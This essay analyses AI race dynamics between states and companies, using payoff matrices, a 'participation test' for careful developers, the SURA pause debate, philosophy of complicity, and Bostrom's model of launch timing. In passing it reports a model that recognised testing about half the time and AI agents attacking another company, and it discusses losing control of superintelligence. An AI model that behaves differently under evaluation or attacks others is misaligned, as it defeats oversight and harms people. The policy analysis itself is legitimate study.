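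War belongs in d as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI. Inspectors can't count AI capability as they can missiles and aircraft, so each side may go into a crisis believing that it would win. A government that expects a rival's AI to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles might strike early. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make governments quicker to fire. Such a war could happen even if alignment succeeds, so a developer that trusts its own safety work should still include it in d.

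### What winning is worth

The case for racing usually assumes that the winner gains an enormous advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing more dangerous. They work out what follows if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and know what is at stake.

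If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. The leader could hope that its rival hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the project would need so much construction and electricity. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety.

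The same premise implies a risk of losing control of the system. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably also have to improve very fast to give one country a decisive advantage before rivals could catch up or interfere, and that speed would make it even harder to control.

Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could make a coup at home much easier.

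This argument works best against people who say that the winner takes all. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage can agree with every step and still want to move quickly. But on that view losing is survivable, so there is much less reason to accept a serious chance of catastrophe. In the worked game, assuming that the winner takes all raises the value of winning above 10 and lowers the value of losing below 0, but also raises p. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They show that the prize and the danger grow together, but whether a state should race depends on which grows faster.

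Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much a country would gain by winning the race. It may need to be many generations of AI ahead before it can dominate others, and spies who steal its models could keep the gap small. A rival could also sabotage the project. Even a perfectly obedient system would leave other dangers, such as misuse by whoever controls it, or people gradually handing over power to AI because their competitors do.

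They present their case as a series of changes to a payoff matrix. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The extra dangers lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the result is an assurance game. They say only the order of the numbers matters.

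The conclusion depends mostly on that increase from 3 to 5. Without it, a country whose rival stops gets 3 either way, and a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping, so racing is never worse and is sometimes better. A sceptic who thinks cooperation between the United States and China would achieve little can therefore accept the rest of the paper and still favour racing. The worked game is just as sensitive to the value of a shared stop. With p at 2%, racing dominates if a shared stop is worth 5. If joint safety research raised that value to 8, a shared stop would be worth more than the 7.8 a country gets by racing alone, and the countries would be in an assurance game even at that low risk.

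Threats could change the payoffs too. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any superintelligence project, which would make it less worthwhile for a state to race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they fear that if projects became secure against cyberattack, deterrence would depend on threats to bomb data centres, possibly in a nuclear-armed state.

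### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

A critic of racing can appeal to governments' self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate how bad a state must think catastrophe is before a moratorium becomes its own best choice. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the mathematics themselves.

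Two states choose between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still build superintelligence first. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The remaining parameter, σ, measures how unpredictable the race is. If L is a state's chance of losing when both pause, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when

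C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For two equally matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a state thinks catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, it should race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if winning brings less of an advantage, or if the race is harder to predict, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. Raising σ to 0.2, for example, lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

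When one state has a lead, the two states' best choices can differ. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and both states think catastrophe is 3 times as bad as winning is good. The leader should pause whatever the other state does, since it will probably win anyway. The follower should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". It suggests that an American government with a comfortable lead would gain less from speeding up than from convincing China that catastrophe would be very bad for China too.

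The 15% comes from surveys of researchers, so it is the same kind of judgement as the estimates of p(doom). The model also leaves out the option of continuing development while spending more on safety, and it assumes that the race ends as soon as somebody wins. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes to show that governments are moving towards the thresholds, but these are better evidence of what researchers and voters fear than of what a president would give up. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, where the research began, concedes that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

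Work at the research organisation RAND supports part of this picture. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop the technology, so the two countries choose between a normal and a faster pace, and neither can prevent its arrival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

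### The replies from supporters of racing

**Verification is hard.** One defender quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thinks any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. This dispute is about how confident a country can be that its rival has really stopped. If r is that probability, then in the worked game with p = 10% and d = 2%, stopping is worth 5r − 10(1 − r) and racing is worth −r − 7.6(1 − r). Stopping is better if r is above about 29%, so a country could have serious doubts about its rival and still be right to stop. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less reliable verification has to be.

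At p = 2%, a country would want to race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so verification alone would not be enough. The treaty would need a penalty of more than 2.8 to remove that incentive.

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is obeying a treaty may also learn its military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite research attributing the rarity of arms control to this problem. They are hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence because a project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and because it would look different from civilian AI. The second reason is doubtful because frontier developers train the models they sell in the same kind of data centre. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would also be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

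A country's own conduct also affects r. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing may persuade its rival that it must race too. This danger is real because the evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence in particular is thin.

**The rival may rate the risk lower.** Suppose A believes p is 10%, B believes it is 2%, and both put d at 2%. B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. A would have stopped if B had, but with B racing, A expects −7.6 from racing and −10 from stopping, so it races too. One government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race the other did not want. The RAND model excludes this case by giving both countries the same perceptions, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work.

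This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a treaty would be easy, but it also gives A a reason to share its evidence of danger with B. If B came to agree that p was 10%, a shared stop would become possible. Sharing information about danger can therefore help, whereas information about capability makes things worse in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A government could publish what it knows about failures of control without revealing how far ahead it is.

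**Being second may be intolerable.** In the worked game losing is worth 0, which is mild for a country that expects a hostile power to rule over it. If losing is worth −50 instead, stopping is no longer dominant at p = 10% and d = 6%. A country that stops while its rival races gets −55, and one that also races gets −32.8, so the countries are back in an assurance game. With d = 2%, the confidence a country needs that its rival will stop before it can safely stop too rises from 29% to about 81%, which makes verification much more important.

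Losing can't be bad enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing, so how bad losing would be doesn't affect whether it should race. Fear of coming second is a reason to demand strong proof that the rival has stopped, but not a reason to race once the country has that proof.

Without such proof, a state that cares most about its own survival may still go ahead. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will build superintelligence. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under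 the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

Governments can also make losing the race less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever comes, including AI-enabled attacks by an adversary, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If such defences brought the value of losing back from −50 to 0, the United States would need to be only 29% confident that its rival would stop, rather than 81%, before stopping itself.

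## Testing the claim that someone less careful would build it anyway

Companies have less power than governments to negotiate an end to a race. A company that fears its own technology usually defends itself instead by arguing that someone will build superintelligence anyway, that the other developers are less careful, and that the world is therefore safer with this company among the leaders. It is promising lower risk to everyone, including people who gain nothing if it wins, whereas a country that races is usually seeking its own advantage.

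### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic has made the claim most fully. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it argued that many of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers can't make much progress on them without such systems to study. It admitted that safety research on large models could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working far behind the frontier. As an example of its own restraint, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

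In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have. The company writes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it anyway a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

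Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put the claim more strongly on 29 September 2026, when she wrote, "You can't do safety from second place." *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists the line among the topics of an interview. The 2023 argument only required Anthropic to be near the frontier. A company six months behind the leader has systems about as capable as the leader's were six months ago, and can do a great deal of safety research on them. Heck's line is more convincing about the final stage, because if the first superintelligence is the one that goes wrong, a careful developer in second place will be too late to prevent it.

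### The participation test

Suppose that one developer will be the first to build superintelligence, and that the main danger comes from that first system. Let a be the probability of catastrophe if the careful developer is first, and b the probability if a careless one is. Let r be the careful developer's chance of being first if it takes part. Its participation also speeds everyone up, by attracting money and forcing rivals to respond, and d is the risk this adds. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is b. If it takes part, the risk is

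ra + (1 − r)b + d

so taking part lowers the risk only if

r(b − a) > d.

A company can be far more careful than its rivals and still fail this test if it is unlikely to win or speeds up the race too much.

With invented values of a = 20%, b = 30% and r = 40%, the benefit of taking part is 40% of 10 percentage points, or 4 points. If d is 2 points, the risk is 28% if the careful developer joins and 30% if it doesn't, so it should join. If d is 5 points, joining raises the risk to 31%, so it should abstain.

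The result also depends on who the rivals are and how they react. The table starts from the example with d at 2 points and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk if it joins | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
| A close race makes it cut corners, so a is 28% | 31.2% | 30% |
| Its rivals are fairly careful on average, so b is 26% | 25.6% | 26% |
| Rivals copy its precautions, so b falls to 28% if it joins | 26.8% | 30% |
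| Rivals cut corners to keep up with it, so b rises to 35% if it joins | 31% | 30% |

A close race matters because precautions take time and money. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training, or by delaying when something looks risky, but that they need a lead to do so. If the leaders paused, he thinks, the laggards would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored a message in the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) This argument is good for a careful company with a comfortable lead but poor for one that is level with its rivals, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the leader gives up its precautions as its lead shrinks.

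Rivals' reactions are hard to predict. Amodei hopes they will copy the leader's safety practices. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company holds back, its competitors can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A careful competitor would not trigger that clause but would still add to the pressure not to hold back.

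### How much safer the careful company is

Outsiders have little evidence about the gap between a and b. According to Rodriguez, testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway. Conduct like this makes Anthropic's claim plausible, but it counts in Anthropic's favour only if Anthropic would have held back a model in the same position. OpenAI had also paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces Amodei's statement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for similar reasons. Nobody could infer a 10-point difference in the risk of catastrophe from those two delays.

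The industry's history is another reason for doubt. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely to put more emphasis on safety. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer approach. So three of the four companies that Martin counted at the top in September 2026 began partly as alternatives to a developer their founders trusted less.

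The companies that make this claim can't all be the most careful. Suppose three new companies each believe that their own risk is 20% and everyone else's is 30%, while in fact every company's risk is 30%. Each estimates its chance of winning at 40% and adds 2 percentage points of risk by joining. Each passes the test by its own figures, but together they raise the risk from 30% to 36%. A board that applies the test should therefore get its values for a and b from people who don't work for the company or own shares in it.

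Anthropic can reply that the earlier founders' mistakes don't prove that it is making one. It can add that a race already existed in 2021, so its own entry changed the speed less than OpenAI's had. That may be right, but a latecomer to a crowded field is also less likely to be first, so the benefit of its entry shrinks along with the harm.

### The chance of a general halt

So far the test assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever the careful developer does. Let h be the probability that its staying out brings about a general halt that would not otherwise have happened, and let c be the risk that remains under a halt, which might collapse or end too early. If the developer stays out, the risk is now (1 − h)b + hc, so taking part is better only if

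r(b − a) − d > h(b − c).

In the first example, the left side is 2 points. If c is 10%, the right side is 20 points times h, so staying out is better if h exceeds 10%. The words "coming regardless" in Claude's constitution amount to assuming that h is zero.

Several people who could stop have said they might do so together. According to Shapira's *Special Report*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. In March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 424* that Anthropic had expressed interest in a mutual pause without committing to one. He thought the idea was reasonable but very unlikely to happen. Each company is waiting for the rest. If one of the leaders stopped, the others would know that somebody was willing to go first, but nobody knows whether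 they would follow.

Taking part could also make a halt more likely, in which case h is negative. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, its role would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. A company that trains frontier models sees failures that outsiders don't, and legislators may take a warning more seriously from a business that would lose money from a halt.

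Lobbying can undo this advantage. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose their power to halt dangerous models. If Wiblin has described the draft correctly, Anthropic was using its influence to make it harder for governments to force a halt. Amodei's later proposals would let the government block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, so the company may since have begun using its influence to make a halt easier.

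### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In October 2026 Alexander published a post, "Against SURA", which set off a dispute still going on in December. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". His definition, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes three demands to the movement, all directed at those who take alignment seriously. Companies must stop even if they expect others to race on. Employees must quit, whatever their job and however their company compares with its competitors. Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect China to continue.

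Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. Months earlier, he had written *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue about an opponent who hears every proposal for a mutual pause as a plan for America to stop alone. His objection to SURA concerns what happens if Plan A fails.

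His fallback is Plan C, which Buterin (2026) describes in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system as safe as possible. Finally, they release it just before the others catch up.

Alexander thinks SURA would ruin this plan because the only people likely to obey it are those who care about alignment. Their companies would drop out and the others would keep racing. In terms of the participation test, the companies that dropped out would give up the whole benefit r(b − a) for a small chance h of a general halt.

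He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and gives a really good version of Plan C a success rate of over 90%. When a critic challenged the second figure, he explained that a really good version would be much better than what he expects to happen, so its risk should be a little less than half of 25%. He based this estimate on his general impression of the danger and didn't work through the chance that each step would succeed. The estimate also applies only to the plan at its best. If the companies had a one in four chance of carrying it out that well, with a 10% risk, the risk in all other cases would have to average 30% to give 25% overall. Someone deciding whether to support those companies needs the average across all cases.

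The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it "extremely wild" to expect companies acting alone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Habryka rejects the premise that the careful developer would be much safer. Someone this pessimistic might put a at 85% and b at 90%. With r at 40%, taking part would then lower the risk by only 2 percentage points, even if d were zero. If a halt would reduce the risk from 90% to 10%, h would need to be only 2.5% to justify staying out. This explains why people who are very pessimistic about alignment will support a pause that they admit is unlikely.

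Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's case, agreeing that the fallback matters and calling this Alexander's strongest point. **He rejects the premise that calling on people to stop must damage the fallback.** It would if every safety-minded employee quit, but nobody expects that. He thinks the resignations and warnings that are likely in practice would probably help both plans, though he isn't sure. He also doubts that the companies are competent enough to carry out a good plan even if they had one, and points out that nobody has a satisfactory plan for what to do with superintelligence even if alignment succeeds.

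Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, holds Alexander to a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Alexander had once praised logical argument as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin regards Plan C as the opposite of these ideals. An American nationalist can also say that powerful AI is dangerous and that his side, being good, must therefore build it first. **Buterin rejects the premise that a developer may race because it believes it is the good one.** He claims only medium confidence in all this.

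Geoffrey Irving raised a more practical objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He wrote that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the proposal, since a company could also pause on the condition that it resumes if the others don't follow.

Alexander replied to Buterin that he too prefers bargains in which everybody gains, which is why two kinds of pause are his first choices. But he denies that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes four comparisons he gave. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He would welcome a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons but wouldn't want one country to disarm alone. He dislikes Twitter but stays on it because, if good people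 left, bad people would dominate it.

Ben Pace answered with comparisons in which both sides are building something deadly. In the first, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government defeats the cartels, should it reward the second militia or arrest it too? In another, a country builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before a worse country does. In a third, people create a lethally addictive social network to compete with an equally lethal one, and plan to make theirs safe once everybody has joined. In the last, a company working on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

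The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in the values they assume for a, b and h. A Ukrainian victory would not kill everyone, so the value of a is near zero in Alexander's war comparison. Pace's second militia is nearly as dangerous as the cartels, which makes b − a small, and the government in his example is strong enough to arrest both, which makes h large. He also asks his question after the government has dealt with the cartels, while Alexander asks what to do if nobody can. The nuclear comparison looks closest to AI, though a nuclear deterrent can work for decades without anyone firing it, while Plan C ends with the release of the system.

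### Whether lowering the risk is enough

Even if a company passes the test and lowers the risk from 30% to 28%, it may still be the one that builds the system that kills everyone. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best results), but that building such a system looks wrong by a deontologist's standards. He accepts that a person might sometimes have to do it anyway, but he completely rejects the excuse that someone else will do the evil thing if they don't.

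The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist is considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons and knows someone else will take it if he refuses. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he thought the excuse could sometimes be valid, but only after the scientist had counted the less obvious effects. Refusing might encourage others to refuse, and accepting might make the work look respectable.

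Glover was harsher about the related excuse that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a bandit who causes a hundredth of a harm is responsible for a hundredth of it. The same reasoning applies to d, which may be the sum of small contributions by thousands of engineers and investors.

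Anthropic claims to make the outcome better, which Glover's scientist cannot claim. Bernard Williams described a closer case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Anyone who counts only consequences will tell George to accept. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, since George himself would be doing the research. He did not think this settled every case. In a companion example, he thought a man should probably shoot one prisoner to save nineteen others.

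George helps by working slowly, because the weapons don't improve during the months he wastes. A frontier developer that wants to be first has to work faster than the zealot it hopes to displace. George's excuse applies to it only if the benefit of its extra care outweighs the harm of its extra speed, which is what the participation test measures.

Later philosophers have tried to explain how people can be responsible for harm that would have happened without them. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither has made him worse off, but together they have killed him. The same problem arises in an industry where each of four companies can truthfully say that the other three would have built superintelligence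 anyway. If that excused one company, it would excuse all four, and nobody would be responsible for the result. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases responsibility on a person's intention to take part in a joint project. On his view, a member of a bomber crew shares responsibility for destroying a city even if the raid would have succeeded without him.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity comes in degrees, depending on how bad the wrong is, how essential the contribution is, what the contributor knows, and whether he shares the wrongdoer's aim. They also think a person can be complicit and still be right to continue. Aid agencies faced this choice in 1994, when perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide controlled many of the refugee camps across the border. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other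 agencies stayed because the refugees still needed treatment.

This account suits a safety researcher at an AI company, who contributes to a dangerous project while trying to prevent the harm. It doesn't suit the company, because a company whose own system causes the catastrophe is not an accomplice to somebody else's act. Anthropic seems to accept this, since in Claude's constitution it describes the competitive pressure but still takes full responsibility for its actions. But accepting responsibility doesn't give a company the right to expose everyone else to the risk.

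### Employees who left and employees who joined

The participation test also applies to employees, on a smaller scale. If a researcher quits, the company will usually hire someone else, so her effect is the difference between her and her replacement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety researcher lowers a by a tenth of a point compared with her replacement. With r at 40%, she lowers the world's risk by 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,500. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 3.2 million lives on average. A colleague whose work adds 0.04 points to d does as much harm as the safety researcher does good. A rule that both should quit doesn't account for this difference, which is one of Alexander's complaints about SURA.

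Jacob Coxon spent three years making models more capable at OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model (Sharma and Monalisa, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*). On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He left before his stock options vested, and his posts drew more than 100 million views (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, so his resignation had its effect mainly through the attention it attracted.

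Within days Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and within another day Altman and Musk had agreed with him. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, finds the sequence suspiciously convenient for the companies but doesn't call it staged. Coxon was not solely responsible for what followed. In Schneider's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that his post reached people who had never followed AI safety, but she traces the public mood back to July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to widespread anger about data centres. It is also hard to estimate h from one spectacular case, because most resignations go unnoticed. Amodei was still calling a stop infeasible in November.

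Employees can also object without leaving. Over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Sun dates to July. Wiblin argues that staff who complain loudly have influence because companies fear that their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys and that recruiting will become harder. Employees have much less of this influence if their threat to quit isn't credible.

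Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a well-known report on the risk from power-seeking AI, made the opposite choice. In November 2025 he explained in a blog post why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character. He gave the technology a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought Anthropic faced the same competitive pressures as other companies and had a serious chance of playing an important part in such a catastrophe. He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He joined because he thought work on the character and values of AI systems could help prevent the worst outcomes.

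So Carlsmith could accept most of the case against Anthropic and still think his own job would do good. His position is strongest if his work lowers *a* and hardly affects speed. But a more reliable and likeable Claude also sells better, and the money pays for the next model. The company also looks more respectable when a well-known critic joins, and Glover wanted people to count side effects of this kind.

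Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Carlsmith a "sellout" in an interview published as Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She thinks nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. She wants elected governments to stop development and decide later whether to restart it, and she suspects that people with shares in the companies are hoping to win. She estimates the risk of disaster at 50 to 60%, but says she would find it intolerable even below 50%. She and Carlsmith both object to private companies imposing this danger, but they disagree about whether someone who objects may help from inside one.

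An employee who relies on the company's good intentions should check them independently. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* urges Anthropic's staff to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. Samin claims that the company lobbied against binding safety rules and mostly failed to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic did tell the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Samin also claims that when Anthropic's lobbyists talk privately with officials about extinction risk, they sound much like OpenAI's. He suggests that employees ask those officials.

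## Weighing the cost of delay against the chance of catastrophe

A developer with no rivals would still have one reason to hurry. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and a superintelligence that served human interests might learn to prevent such deaths.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case of this kind. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risks add up. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many healthy years. Whether and when he should have it depends partly on whether a better surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays alive, whereas someone who refuses superintelligence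 will die anyway, probably within a few decades.

The comparison depends on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. When a patient dies in surgery, other people live on and have children, but if superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no later generations. The person-affecting view gives that loss no weight. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who might come to exist, for future work.

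### The cut-off for launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. If a death rate stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate. Without superintelligence, then, an average person can expect 1/m0 more years. With an immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x, the same person can expect (1 − x)/m1 years. Launching gives the longer expected life if

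x < 1 − m1/m0

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. For life after success, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The cut-off for the chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The break-even chance of success is only about 3%, because success would give people 35 times as many years as the default.

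If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year after success were worth two of today's, the cut-off would rise to 67%.

These percentages refer only to the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so an even higher chance of misalignment could be tolerable. Forum critics reply that survival could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used an obedient AI to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the cut-off would be much lower, and launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 49%.

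### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation while surgeons improve. Let p(t) be the chance of catastrophe if the launch takes place in t years. Someone alive today can then expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m1 years that follow. Taking the derivative of E(t) shows that further waiting lengthens expected life as long as the yearly fall in p is greater than

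m0(1 − p) − m1

During a year of waiting, a share m0 of the population dies, and each of these people loses a 1 − p chance of the long life. In return, people get a year of ordinary life before taking the risk, which is worth a fraction m1 of the long life.

If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year (from 20% to 18%, for example, and not from 20% to 10%), the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Waiting stops paying when p has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The following results are calculations from the model:

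| Starting risk | Life expectancy after success | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,400 years | 8.1 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 1,400 years | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 20% | 60 years | 10.8 years | 6.4% |

The two waits for a 1,400-year life match the ones Bostrom gives, and the 60-year case comes from the formula in his appendix. (Using 10% as the continuous rate would shorten the first wait to 3.5 months, so nobody should take the exact month seriously.)

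The first and last cases have the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, and differ only in what success brings. Yet the best wait grows from eight months in the first to almost eleven years in the last. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on the claim that superintelligence would stop people from ageing. If AI cured most major diseases, as Amodei expects, but people still grew old, the 60-year case would fit better.

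The assumed death rate matters just as much. Bostrom sets m0 at 2.5%, the yearly chance of dying for someone with 40 years left if the risk is the same at every age. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. Using 0.8% in the waiting rule lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years when the starting risk is 20%. The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise.

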